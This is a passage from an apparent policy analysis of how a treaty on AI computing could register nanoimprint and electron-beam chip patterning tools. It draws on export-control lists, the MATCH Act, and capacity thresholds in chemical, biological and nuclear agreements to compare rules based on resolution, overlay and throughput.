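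The conversion rate rarely decides whether the entry applies, because any one of the five features is enough. All of Multibeam's columns, for example, have another of the five, which is steering the beam with electric fields. A treaty could set a much higher threshold for the conversion rate, but it would have to add up the rates of all the converters in a machine, since many slow columns can match a fast one. Even then, the test would not suit a writer like Mapper's, where the relevant figure is how fast it receives pattern data.

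Other entries use measures that would transfer more easily. One covers annealing equipment (machines that heat wafers to repair or alter the silicon) if it processes more than 0.005 square metres of wafer a minute, which is about four 300 mm wafers an hour. Measuring area stops an owner from avoiding the threshold by using smaller wafers. The entries for ion implanters use beam current, which an inspector could also check on an electron writer. The table compares the American figures with those that would match a threshold of 0.3 wafer-layers per hour.

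| Quantity | Figure in the American list | Figure matching 0.3 wafer-layers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer area a minute | 50 cm² (annealing) | 3.5 cm² |
| Beam positions a second | 3 million (electron-beam systems) | About 70 billion |
| Beam current | From 1 µA (ion implanters in 3B994) | 1.8 µA |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are based on 30% coverage. The figure for positions is also based on 5 nm steps, and the figure for current on a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre.

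The American list also has a precedent for combining speed with accuracy. Entry 3B001.c.4 covers certain machines that etch deep holes through silicon. Manufacturers use these holes to connect stacked memory chips. The entry applies to machines that etch faster than 7 micrometres a minute, keep depth variation across the wafer to 2% or less, and make holes at least ten times as deep as wide. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the speed and uniformity limits because high-volume manufacturing needs both throughput and yield. The same reasoning would support a joint test of speed and overlay for patterning tools.

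### The lists of Wassenaar, the European Union and Japan

The 45 nm test for imprint tools and the 15 nm and 27 nm tests for direct-write tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on lists of military and dual-use goods to control. Each member applies the lists through its own law. The European Union's dual-use regulation repeats these entries almost word for word, Japan has equivalents in its export rules, and none of these versions includes a test of speed.

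The American overlay bands for imprint tools seem to have no counterpart in the other lists. This changes little for Canon's stepper, whose line width meets the shared 45 nm test. It matters more for how strictly a government treats a license application, because the shared lists only identify the goods to control and leave licensing decisions to each member.

Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so countries that want new chip controls have increasingly acted outside it. Japan has controlled another 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, including lithography, etching and inspection machines, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) then added entries to match partner countries' controls.

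A treaty could benefit from the common wording, since exporters in all these countries already classify their tools by it. Old licence files would help a treaty body find machines that buyers in non-allied countries imported. They would help less with Chinese-made machines, because China does not belong to Wassenaar and its toolmakers sell mostly at home.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, is a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment. As introduced in April 2026, it covers imprint and electron-beam tools by reference, without naming them. Everything in 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 would fall under the new controls unless officials decide otherwise. The bill would deny licences for sales of covered equipment to China, except for existing foreign-owned plants.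 It covers immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics".

This would make the lack of a speed test a bigger problem. A Chinese university that wants a foreign electron-beam writer may face a licence application under the present entries. Under the bill as introduced, it would face a policy of denial unless officials exempted the machine. Officials could also leave out equipment that China already makes in high volume at a standard comparable to the market leader's. Neither Xizhi nor the PL-SR appears to meet that standard yet.

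The bill has changed since then. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). An amendment removed a blanket ban on one type of etching machine, according to Tom's Hardware (*Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), the group includes the MATCH Act, and negotiators have replaced its ban on servicing tools with a licence requirement.

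Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and allied opposition was growing. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch objections at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed. A treaty registry would depend even more on agreement, because it would need foreign governments to open plants to inspection as well as restrict sales.

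### Why a licence is not a registration

American export-licensing rules apply to transactions, namely exporting a tool, re-exporting it from another country, or transferring it within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a transfer within a foreign country as a change in the tool's use or user. In its example, an exporter ships a tool to a warehouse, and the buyer later installs it in the plant for which it was always intended. Moving the tool from the warehouse to the plant needs no new licence, but a registry would have to record the move so that inspectors could find the tool.

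Tools that stay in one country may never need an export licence, and a registry based only on future exports would miss them. Zhejiang University can use Xizhi in Hangzhou, and SecureFoundry can run its own writer in the United States, without exporting anything. The same is true of the Canon stepper in Texas now that its owner has it.

Export licensing can still affect an installed tool that needs supplies or services from abroad. If the American government imposes a new licence requirement after a sale, the supplier needs a licence for each later software key. Controls on spare parts and servicing can give regulators similar leverage, as long as the owner depends on a foreign supplier.

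The MATCH Act comes closer to a registry in that it would require officials to give Congress two lists each year. One would list covered equipment. The other would list Chinese plants that make advanced chips or belong to certain companies, and would name each plant's owner. But the equipment list would describe types of machine rather than individual machines, and American officials would have to compile both lists themselves because owners would have no duty to declare anything.

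Wrongly refusing an export licence can stop a research project or cost a toolmaker a sale worth millions, so regulators have reason to write narrow entries with exceptions for particular buyers. Registering a harmless tool under a treaty is far less disruptive, so the treaty could set a lower speed threshold than an export authority would accept.

The duty to register would also have to fall on someone other than the exporter. Owners of tools already in use would have to declare them by a fixed date and report later upgrades and moves. Domestic makers would have to declare each tool before its first use, including any they kept for themselves.

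## Capacity thresholds in chemical, biological and nuclear agreements

Governments that control weapons technology have long had to choose whether to list equipment by what it can do or by how much it can make. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, mostly regulates plants by how much they produce. The Australia Group, an informal network of countries that coordinate export licensing, sets limits on the size or performance of individual machines. Nuclear exporters list centrifuge parts by design, whereas the 2015 agreement with Iran capped the number and type of centrifuges. Each approach left gaps that would also matter for patterning tools.

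### Declared tonnages in the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention groups chemicals into three schedules, based roughly on their commercial use and their relevance to warfare, according to UK government inspection guidance (2016). Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin. Schedule 2 contains other toxic chemicals and precursors that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a raw material for plastics.

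The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets one threshold for declaring a plant site and a higher one for inspecting it.

| Chemicals | Declare above (a year) | Inspect above (a year) | Years that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, specially marked toxic chemicals | 1 kg | 10 kg | Any of the past three, or the next |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Any of the past three, or the next |
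| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Any of the past three, or the next |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | The past one, or the next |

Schedule 2 thresholds apply to processing or consuming a chemical as well as producing it. A plant that stops work must still be declared for three years, and a plant that expects to exceed a threshold must be declared before it does so. States submit their forecasts at least 60 days before the year begins and must declare any extra activity at least five days before it starts.

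Setting the inspection threshold higher than the declaration threshold lets the treaty body know about many more plants than it has to visit. A treaty on patterning tools could do the same, for example by requiring declarations from a throughput of 0.09 wafer-layers per hour and inspections from 0.9.

The limits for Schedule 1 are far lower. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a country to hold no more than 1 tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A laboratory is exempt from declaration only if it makes less than 100 g a year, and none of it for protective purposes. The Schedule 3 threshold is 300,000 times as high. The criteria in the *Annexure on Chemicals*, published by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), help explain the difference. Schedule 1 chemicals can be lethal enough to serve as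 weapons and have little or no peaceful use, so small amounts matter and strict limits burden few legitimate businesses. A 100 g threshold for phosgene would cover a large part of the plastics industry. For patterning tools, the closest equivalent would be a lower throughput threshold for tools with better overlay.

### Design capacity and actual output

A plant's design capacity is the output its engineers calculate it could achieve, as distinct from what it actually produces. The convention also uses nameplate capacity, which is the output demonstrated in test runs under conditions "optimized for maximum quantity". Law Insider's *Production Capacity definition* reproduces the convention's wording, which uses design capacity only if no nameplate figure exists.

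The three figures can differ widely for a patterning tool. Mapper calculated that its full design would pattern 10 wafer-layers per hour, but the machine it built reached 0.7. A four-station Canon cluster can imprint about 90 an hour, or 630,000 a year, but a laboratory using one to make prototypes might imprint only 100 wafers a year. A treaty that counted past output would treat the laboratory's cluster as harmless, although in about three days it could imprint the 6,350 wafer-layers needed for the yardstick output.

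Nameplate capacity is the better basis for a registry, as long as the test run uses the reference job. Otherwise a rating like Multibeam's 25 wafers an hour for writing identity codes would count as the machine's capacity.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses capacity only in places. Schedule 2 plants must declare it, and inspectors consider it when they decide how often to return. But whether a plant must be declared depends on its output. A plant able to make 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical needs no declaration under that schedule if it made none last year and plans none next year. The treaty partly closes this gap by also covering sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals. Like patterning tools, such plants can make many different products, which is the reason the UK government gives for their relevance.

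Inspections under Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention are also sparse. The treaty body chooses sites at random, and the yearly limit for each country is three visits plus 5% of the sites it declares under Schedule 3 and the rules for unlisted chemicals, up to a total of 20. A country with 100 such sites receives at most eight visits a year, each with at least 120 hours' notice. The Canon cluster could finish its three days of imprinting within that notice period. For fast tools, inspectors would probably learn more from a sealed wafer counter than from an occasional visit. Schedule 1 provides a precedent, since the treaty body monitors declared facilities there with on-site instruments.

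### Fermenters and the problem of small vessels

A fermenter grows bacteria or cells in liquid, which can be used to make either vaccines or biological weapons. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters with an internal volume of 20 litres or more if they can work without releasing aerosols. Governments apply the list through national law. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) updated the American controls on fermenters to match the list.

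The threshold was 100 litres until June 2002. The Australia Group's *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons* presents the cut as protection against terrorists, and *Australia Group Concludes New Chem-Bio Control Measures* (Brugger, 2002) reports that officials gave the same reason. The earlier lists were meant to stop states from acquiring militarily useful material, but terrorists could cause panic with much less. The threshold fell because smaller amounts now worried governments, not because fermenters had changed. If a treaty based its speed threshold on one million accelerators a year and its members later came to fear 10,000, they would have to cut the threshold a hundredfold and then find all the tools that owners had never declared.

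Volume is easy to establish because an exporter can read it from the specification and an inspector can measure it without running the machine. It is a less reliable guide to output, since a 20-litre vessel emptied every week processes more than 1,000 litres a year. Beam current is similarly easy to establish for electron-beam writers, but it has the same limitation because a slow writer can run for years.

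The volume limit also applies to each fermenter separately. Six 19-litre vessels together hold 114 litres, more than one vessel at the old limit, but each is below the new 20-litre limit. In its guidance to industry, the Australia Group asks sellers to watch for fermenters below 20 litres in "aggregate orders" or in designs for combined systems. The guidance does not itself require a licence. Since 2002, the group has also required members to be able to regulate any export, listed or not, that a buyer could use in a chemical or biological weapons programme, but this helps only if someone notices the buyer's purpose.

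Other entries and treaties handle the problem better:

- **Peptide synthesizers:** the Australia Group adds up the largest vessels that a machine can run in parallel, so ten small vessels count the same as one large one.
- **Filtration equipment:** the threshold is 1 square metre of filter for a complete system but only 0.2 for a component, which makes it harder to buy a large system in pieces.
- **Schedule 1 facilities:** the Chemical Weapons Convention limits each reaction vessel in a country's main facility to 100 litres, and all vessels above 5 litres to a combined 500.

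The Schedule 1 rule would suit a plant full of slow electron-beam writers, since 18 single-beam writers at 0.017 wafer-layers per hour each would together exceed 0.3. An equivalent of the 5-litre floor would have to be set carefully. At the 5 nA beam current that suits 7 nm-class wiring, each writer patterns less than 0.001 wafer-layers per hour, so even a low floor could exclude all 1,100 machines needed for the yardstick output. The treaty would also have to add up tools by owner or country, since an owner could spread them over several sites.

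The Australia Group controls a spray dryer only if it evaporates between 0.4 and 400 kg of water an hour, produces particles of about 10 micrometres or less, and can be sterilised in place. Like the American entry for deep etching, this combines speed with quality, so a fast dryer that makes coarse powder is not controlled. For machines that make DNA, the test is the length of strand they can produce, with no minimum speed. A single long strand may be enough to do harm, whereas a single AI accelerator is not.

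### Centrifuges by design and by number

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons typically use uranium with about 90%. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so that the heavier isotope, uranium-238, drifts outwards. One centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so an enrichment plant connects thousands of them in cascades.

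The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines*, an agreement among exporting countries, list centrifuge parts by design. They cover rotor tubes that are specially designed for centrifuges, have thin walls and a diameter of 75 to 650 mm, and are made of certain strong materials. The entry sets no minimum output, so even a single tube is covered. The American list, NRC's *Appendix B to Part 110*, still used the same diameter range for centrifuges in August 2026. For some other parts that are easy to make, the guidelines note that the quantity ordered can reveal the buyer's purpose.

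Listing tools by design avoids disputes over speed. A registry would list Prinano's PL-SR as a nanoimprint stepper even though nobody has published its throughput. But centrifuge rotors have almost no use besides uranium enrichment, whereas patterning tools have many uses, so a similar list would also cover electron-beam writers at universities. Such lists also need regular revision as technology changes, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group published one update in *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (2023).

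The Iran nuclear agreement, or JCPOA, limited centrifuges that Iran already had. It capped the Natanz plant at 5,060 installed centrifuges of the old IR-1 type for ten years, according to USIP's *The Final Deal*. Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of its total, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that these had to stay under continuous monitoring. Inspectors could therefore establish capacity by counting machines of a known type.

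The type mattered because centrifuges differ in how much separative work they do. Separative work measures the effort of sorting a feed into an enriched product and a depleted waste:

*work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))*

*P*, *W* and *F* are the masses of product, waste and feed, and *p*, *w* and *f* are their shares of uranium-235. *V* is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the share of either one grows beyond half. With masses in kilograms, the result is in separative work units. Producing 28 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Outside analysts estimate that an IR-1 performs a little under one unit a year, so the 5,060 machines would have needed more than a year to do this work.

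The agreement also capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium, because enriching natural uranium to 3.67%, the highest level allowed, takes nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. The limit was 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, which contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235. For chips, the equivalent is a stockpile of finished processor dies like Huawei's.

The Bipartisan Policy Center objected that Iran could start building and stockpiling advanced centrifuges in the agreement's eighth year, giving it a "surge capacity" once the initial limits ended. The agreement also let Iran keep 696 centrifuges installed but idle at its Fordow site. Idle machines still have capacity, so a registry of patterning tools should include tools that are in storage or switched off. The agreement's limits were tested only briefly, because the United States left in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits the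 following year.

### From a significant quantity to an inspection goal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its threshold on an amount of material rather than a number of machines. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium.

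The agency bases its inspection goals on these amounts. At each facility, inspectors try to do enough checks to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity over an accounting period, whether all at once or in small portions. How soon they need to detect a diversion depends on how long it would take to turn the material into weapon parts, which ranges from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium.

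The yardstick output could play the same role for AI chips. A tool that processes 0.9 wafer-layers per hour needs a year to reach it, so an annual check might be enough, whereas a scanner that processes 180 needs about 35 hours. But this number would be much less well established than the nuclear ones. The 8 kg threshold for plutonium may be too high for experienced designers, since the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg, while proposals to ban large AI training runs set limits that differ by a factor of 1,000.

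Well-chosen threshold quantities did not help at sites that inspectors never checked. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that a system focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. In the 1990s the IAEA responded with measures to check whether declarations were complete, including a 1997 model agreement that gave inspectors more information and access. The strongest version of the system has had no known major failure since. Inspectors for a patterning-tool registry would need similar powers to investigate undeclared plants.

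The nuclear comparison does not hold for how machines combine. Weak centrifuges connected in series can enrich uranium to any purity, so adding up their separative work gives a fair measure of the danger. Combining inaccurate patterning tools does not correct their errors, even with repeated exposures. Twenty machines like the FLX-1200 could pattern 14 wafer-layers per hour, but their overlay would still be too poor for a 7 nm-class chip.

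## Which tools each possible registration rule would catch

Combining inaccurate patterning tools does not correct their errors, so a registration rule has to cover accuracy as well as speed. Five simple rules would register very different sets of the machines made by Canon, Prinano, Zhejiang University, Mapper and Multibeam. A limit on resolution alone would register the slowest of the five and leave out Mapper's machine, which is probably hundreds of times as fast. A limit on speed avoids that mistake, but it works only if the treaty also specifies how to measure speed.

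### The five machines side by side

Under the starting assumptions (63 chips per wafer, 50% yield, 20 layers and 7,000 operating hours a year), each wafer-layer per hour of throughput is enough to make about 11,000 H100-size accelerators a year. The last column of the table applies that figure to each machine. These estimates ignore overlay and assume the plant has solved its defect problems, so they are not forecasts.

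| Machine | Finest lines (nm) | Overlay (nm) | Wafer-layers per hour | Accelerators a year from speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon FPA-1200NZ2C, four stations | 14 | 4 or better specified, 3.4 measured | 90 | 990,000 |
| Prinano PL-SR | Below 10 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zhejiang University's Xizhi | 8 | Unknown | Unknown (about 0.0009 if it matches JEOL's JBX-A9) | Unknown (about 10) |
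| Mapper FLX-1200 | 42 | 15–25 | 0.7 | 7,700 |
| Multibeam MBX-300, one chamber | 50 dense, 30 isolated | 9–15 | 1–2 advertised, 0.05–0.23 estimated for dense patterns | 11,000–22,000 advertised, 500–2,500 estimated |

A tool's resolution does not predict its output. The finest lines that the machines in the table can make differ in width by a factor of about six, while their speeds differ by a factor of about 100,000. The slowest machine makes the second-finest lines after Prinano's, or possibly the finest.

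The estimate of Xizhi's speed is the least certain. Wccftech's *China Reportedly Develops Lithography Machine, Not Comparable to ASML’s High‑NA EUV* reports that the machine's point-by-point writing can take hours. If that meant ten hours for a whole wafer, Xizhi would pattern 0.1 wafer-layers per hour, more than 100 times the estimate in the table. If it meant hours for a small sample, the report could be consistent with the table.

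Canon's stepper clearly belongs on a registry. Xizhi does not, at least as a wafer tool, because 100 machines at the estimated speed would make fewer than 1,000 accelerators a year. The PL-SR is impossible to judge without knowing its overlay. Mapper's and Multibeam's machines are borderline. Their overlay is too poor for the fine layers of a modern processor, but an upgrade could improve it, and a plant could use such machines to cut lines that a scanner had printed.

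### Five rules

The thresholds below are set for 14 nm-class chips, because a treaty that limits computing in absolute terms has to cover older accelerators. These chips have lines about 32 nm wide, and a tool that prints them in one step needs overlay of about 6 nm. The throughput threshold is 0.1 wafer-layers per hour.

A limit for 7 nm-class chips would be less reliable, because whether it catches Canon's stepper depends on the overlay error assumed to be tolerable. The earlier estimate of 3.5 nm allows a total overlay error of 20% of the half-pitch, and Shudo and colleagues give 15–20% as the usual range for memory. At 15%, the limit drops to 2.2 nm and Canon's 3.4 nm result no longer meets it. The 14 nm-class limit drops only from 6.1 to 4.4 nm, which Canon's stepper still meets.

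| Rule | Canon | Prinano | Xizhi | Mapper | Multibeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of 32 nm or finer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if isolated lines count |
| Overlay of 6 nm or better | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No | No |
| At least 0.1 wafer-layers per hour | Yes | Almost certainly | Probably not | Yes | Depends on the dose and the number of chambers |
| Resolution and overlay to enter, throughput to set inspections | Yes, strictest inspection | Yes, unless the owner shows poor overlay | Yes, unless the owner shows poor overlay, but no routine inspection | No | No |
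| Every imprint or electron-beam tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**A rule based on resolution alone** would bring many university tools into the registry. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* describes a single-beam writer with 8 nm lines, overlay of ±12 nm and a beam current of at most 100 nanoamperes (nA). The same university's *Eitre-6纳米压印机* describes an imprint machine that prints features of 20 nm or less. The NPS300, a research stepper that imprints features below 20 nm on wafers of up to 300 mm, is an even clearer false alarm, because DirectIndustry gives its overlay as 250 nm, almost 28 times the tolerance of a 28 nm-class chip. Raising the limit from 32 nm to the 45 nm used in the American entry for imprint tools would bring in Mapper's machine but also more laboratory instruments.

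A rule based on **overlay alone** would correctly leave out the NPS300 and Shanghai Jiao Tong University's writer. It would still list Raith's EBPG Plus, a single-beam writer with overlay of 5 nm or better. If the rule also applied to optical machines, it would list some that cannot print fine lines. Canon's *FPA-6300ES6a* describes a scanner that reaches 5 nm overlay with an upgrade but prints lines no narrower than 90 nm.

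Overlay is a better guide among immersion scanners, because their speed has improved along with it. Bits&Chips reports that the overlay error of ASML's best immersion scanners fell from 3 nm on the NXT:1950i, introduced in 2010, to 1.4 nm on the NXT:2000i. Throughput rose from 175 to 275 wafers an hour over the same period. Imprint and electron-beam tools show no such link. For example, Raith's writer has much better overlay than Mapper's machine but is far slower.

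**Throughput alone** would catch Canon's stepper but not Xizhi. It would probably catch the PL-SR too. TrendForce reports that Prinano's machine can join imprints as small as 20 by 20 mm across a 300 mm wafer. A wafer fits roughly 180 of these, so the PL-SR would reach the limit of 0.1 wafer-layers per hour even if each imprint took three minutes. But this rule would also list fast machines that print coarse patterns. Canon's 90 nm scanner, with its speed upgrade, processes 200 wafers an hour, which is 2,000 times the limit.

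**A two-stage rule** would require owners to declare any tool that meets both the resolution and overlay limits, and would then base the level of monitoring on throughput. Tools below 0.1 wafer-layers per hour might need only a declaration, and those between 0.1 and 10 might also need a yearly visit. A tool above 10 could pattern the yardstick output in less than a month, so inspectors would need a sealed wafer counter or something similar.

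With the limits used here, the two-stage rule would miss both Mapper's and Multibeam's machines. Loosening the entry limits to 50 nm lines and 15 nm overlay would cover them, along with many single-beam writers. The owners of those writers would only have to fill in a form under the broader first stage, whereas an overly broad one-stage rule might lead to inspections of every university clean room.

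**A rule for every tool of a named type** is the easiest to apply, because an inspector only has to recognise the machine. It would list all five tools, and nobody could avoid it by withholding performance figures. But it would treat a bench-top press the same as a four-station Canon cluster. As with Canon's stepper in Texas, exempting research tools would not be a safe remedy. LaPedus reports that National Tsing Hua University will use its MBX to train engineers but also plans joint projects with Taiwanese chipmakers. Multibeam markets the MBX-300 for everything from early development to high-volume manufacturing.

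### What a printed sample can prove

The best argument for a resolution limit is that resolution leaves physical evidence. An inspector can take one patterned wafer to an electron microscope, measure its lines and keep it for others to check. The measurement does not depend on how many hours the tool runs each year or how many identical stations it has. The wafer does not show how long the tool took to pattern it.

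A printed sample proves that a tool can print lines that fine, but may not show the finest lines it can print, because the owner may have chosen a coarse pattern. An electron-beam writer's resolution also depends on its settings, because a higher current widens the beam's spot.

The width of the lines in an imprint tool's sample depends as much on the template as on the machine. Canon expects better templates to reduce its finest lines from 14 to 10 nm. A tool could therefore cross a resolution limit because its owner bought a new template. Drafters could avoid this by choosing a limit well above 14 nm, such as the 32 nm limit.

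### Why speed is closer to what a treaty limits

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be controlled. Throughput measures that capacity directly. If a plant doubles the speed of its patterning tools and its other equipment keeps up, it makes twice as many accelerators, whereas halving the line width doesn't change output by a predictable amount.

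Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that developers may need less computing over time to reach dangerous capabilities. If drafters halved the number of undeclared accelerators they were willing to risk, they could halve the throughput limit too. They have no comparable way to convert a smaller number of accelerators into a resolution or overlay limit in nanometres.

The main doubt about throughput is whether a treaty body can measure it. The same machine can run at very different speeds on different jobs, and its owner may want the figure to look low.

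### Rating a tool on a reference job

Multibeam's rating of 25 wafers an hour for identity codes shows why a speed limit needs a fixed test. A suitable reference job would specify:

- **Area:** a full 300 mm wafer, or the same total area on smaller wafers.
- **Pattern:** lines of a stated width that cover 30% of the area.
- **Exposure:** a fixed dose for electron-beam tools, and a maximum number of unfilled spots for imprint tools, so that nobody can gain speed by rushing the filling.
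- **Time:** from loading the first wafer of a batch to unloading the last, including alignment and calibration.
- **Equipment:** every station, column and chamber in use, with all paid features unlocked.

A tool that cannot print the reference job's lines gets a throughput rating of zero, so a throughput rule with a 32 nm reference job is also a resolution test. It would leave out Canon's 90 nm scanner, which is an improvement, but it would also leave out Mapper's FLX-1200. To cover the FLX-1200, drafters would need to add a second job with coarser lines.

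The dose is harder to choose. *Electron multibeam technology for mask and wafer writing* (Platzgummer, Klein and Loeschner, 2013), by engineers at the Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication, explains that makers of the most advanced masks have to raise the dose five- to tenfold, to as much as 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre (µC/cm²), to keep the edges of lines smooth. A violator who accepted rougher edges might use the minimum workable dose of about 9 µC/cm², which would make a writer limited by its beam current 11 times as fast as at 100 µC/cm².

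A treaty could deal with this by using the lowest dose at which anyone has demonstrated the required lines, or by keeping 100 µC/cm² and setting a lower speed limit to leave a margin. The second approach is simpler because the reference job would not have to change whenever someone developed a more sensitive resist.

Uptime affects output much less than dose does. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that an immersion scanner could make up to 2.4 million wafer passes a year, running nonstop at 275 an hour. With 7,000 operating hours, the total is 1.9 million. A treaty rule that assumed nonstop operation for every tool would overstate a well-run tool's output by only about 25%, and owners couldn't lower the figure by reporting long repairs.

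### Checking a speed that an owner understates

An owner can make a tool run slowly during a test. The operator of a Multibeam machine controls how many columns are active, typically 9 to 25 depending on wafer size, according to the company's *5 Facts About MEBL You May Not Know*. At 15 nA per column, which Multibeam's engineers assumed in 2012, a two-chamber machine would be rated at about 0.05 wafer-layers per hour with nine active columns in each chamber and 0.13 with 25. The number of active columns would therefore determine whether the machine exceeded a limit of 0.1.

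A tool's maximum speed can be estimated from its physical limits, without the owner's cooperation in a speed test. For an electron-beam tool, the first limit is beam current. Writing 0.1 wafer-layers per hour takes about 0.6 microamperes (µA) if the beams skip blank areas, or 2 µA if they sweep the whole wafer. Platzgummer and colleagues report that writing 100 wafers an hour requires more than 2 milliamperes. That is more than 20 µA for each wafer-layer per hour, which is consistent with the earlier estimate for beams that sweep the whole wafer.

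The inspector should calculate throughput using all the columns fitted to the machine, at the highest current they can carry, rather than the current during the visit. The stepping rate or data rate may limit throughput further.

An inspector can count an imprint tool's stations to estimate its throughput, since the tool has no beam to measure. Canon lists a two-station machine at 2.7 by 6.6 metres. At the speed per station that Hamaya and colleagues achieved, this machine would pattern about 45 wafer-layers per hour. An owner who claimed that one station patterned only 0.1 wafer-layers per hour would have to explain why each of the 100 imprints on a wafer took six minutes, when Canon's tool takes about 1.5 seconds.

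An owner could evade these checks by removing columns before a visit and refitting them later, or by replacing the electron source with a weaker one. Seals, maintenance records and unannounced visits would make this harder. But even a rough ceiling on speed is useful when the machines on either side of the limit differ by a factor of ten or more.

### When a tool becomes faster

Manufacturers of multi-beam writers have always planned to gain speed by adding beams, columns and machines. SemiWiki describes an early development programme that began with one beam and 0.002 wafers per hour and aimed for 10 wafers per hour, a 5,000-fold increase. Platzgummer and colleagues described a way to reach 100 wafers per hour using a cluster of 10 to 20 machines, with 50 to 100 small columns above each wafer. A competing design by KLA-Tencor, an American equipment maker, had 36 columns writing on six wafers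 at once.

It would be reasonable to require owners to re-register a tool after a fixed gain in speed. If the registration limit is 0.1 wafer-layers per hour, the gain that triggers re-registration could also be 0.1. Measuring the gain from the last declared speed would stop owners from avoiding the rule by adding columns one at a time. The rule could also require the maker or the service company to report the same work, so that the treaty body has two records to compare.

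A resolution or overlay rule would need the same provision for upgrades. Canon's 90 nm scanner needs one upgrade to process 200 wafers an hour and another to reach 5 nm overlay. Upgrades are therefore not a good reason to prefer a resolution or overlay rule to a throughput rule.

### Many slow tools under one owner

Ten tools rated just below a limit of 0.1 can together make almost the yardstick output. For chips, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty must monitor every combination that exceeds its computing threshold. The equivalent for tools is to add up the ratings of all those one owner controls, including through subsidiaries. The treaty would also need a total for each site, because ten nominally separate companies could each put one tool in the same building.

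A limit on each owner's total rating could burden universities if inspectors rated tools carelessly. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's writer would have a rating of 0.017 if an inspector considered only its maximum current of 100 nA, so an owner with six of them would exceed the limit of 0.1. But the writer can scan at most 50 million steps a second. At that speed, with the 5 nm steps suited to 7 nm-class wiring, it would take about 197 days to write the area of one 300 mm wafer-layer. That lowers its rating to 0.0002, so an owner would need more than 470 of them to reach the limit.

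The rating rises for coarser chips. With 8 nm steps, which suit the 32 nm lines of a 14 nm-class chip, the writer would need about 77 days, and an owner would need about 180 machines, still far more than a university would normally have. An owner could calculate the total from the makers' data sheets and would have to file a declaration only if it exceeded the limit.

Adding up an owner's ratings makes sense only for tools accurate enough to do the work, so per-owner totals fit best with a two-stage rule or with a reference job that includes an overlay test.

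### Defects as evidence rather than a limit

A limit on defect density would be a poor legal test for excluding tools that ruin too many chips to make accelerators, because the number of working chips also depends on what share of defects are fatal. Canon's stepper has a published density of 1.1 defects per cm² for each layer. At that density, a four-station cluster imprinting 20 layers could make about 330,000 working accelerators a year if one defect in 100 were fatal, but practically none if one in ten were. The published results do not show which share is closer to the truth.

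The defect count also depends on the inspection machine and the incoming wafers, and its effect on yield depends on how many spare cores the chip has. An owner could also easily fail a cleanliness test on purpose, for example by using an old template.

Good results are much harder to fake, so they are useful evidence that a plant is preparing for production. Inspectors could look for falling defect counts over hundreds of wafers, regular orders for new templates or the purchase of several template-inspection machines. On multi-beam writers, they could look for protection against failed beams. Platzgummer and colleagues describe a mask writer with 262,144 beams and weekly measurements to locate those that fail. Its exposures overlap enough to tolerate up to 100 scattered failures, which they cite as a reason the design suits volume manufacturing.

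Evidence of this kind could justify moving a registered tool to a stricter level of inspection. A tool should stay on the registry even without such evidence, because defect rates can improve quickly and the first sign of improvement might be a working chip.

### A limit of 0.1 wafer-layers per hour

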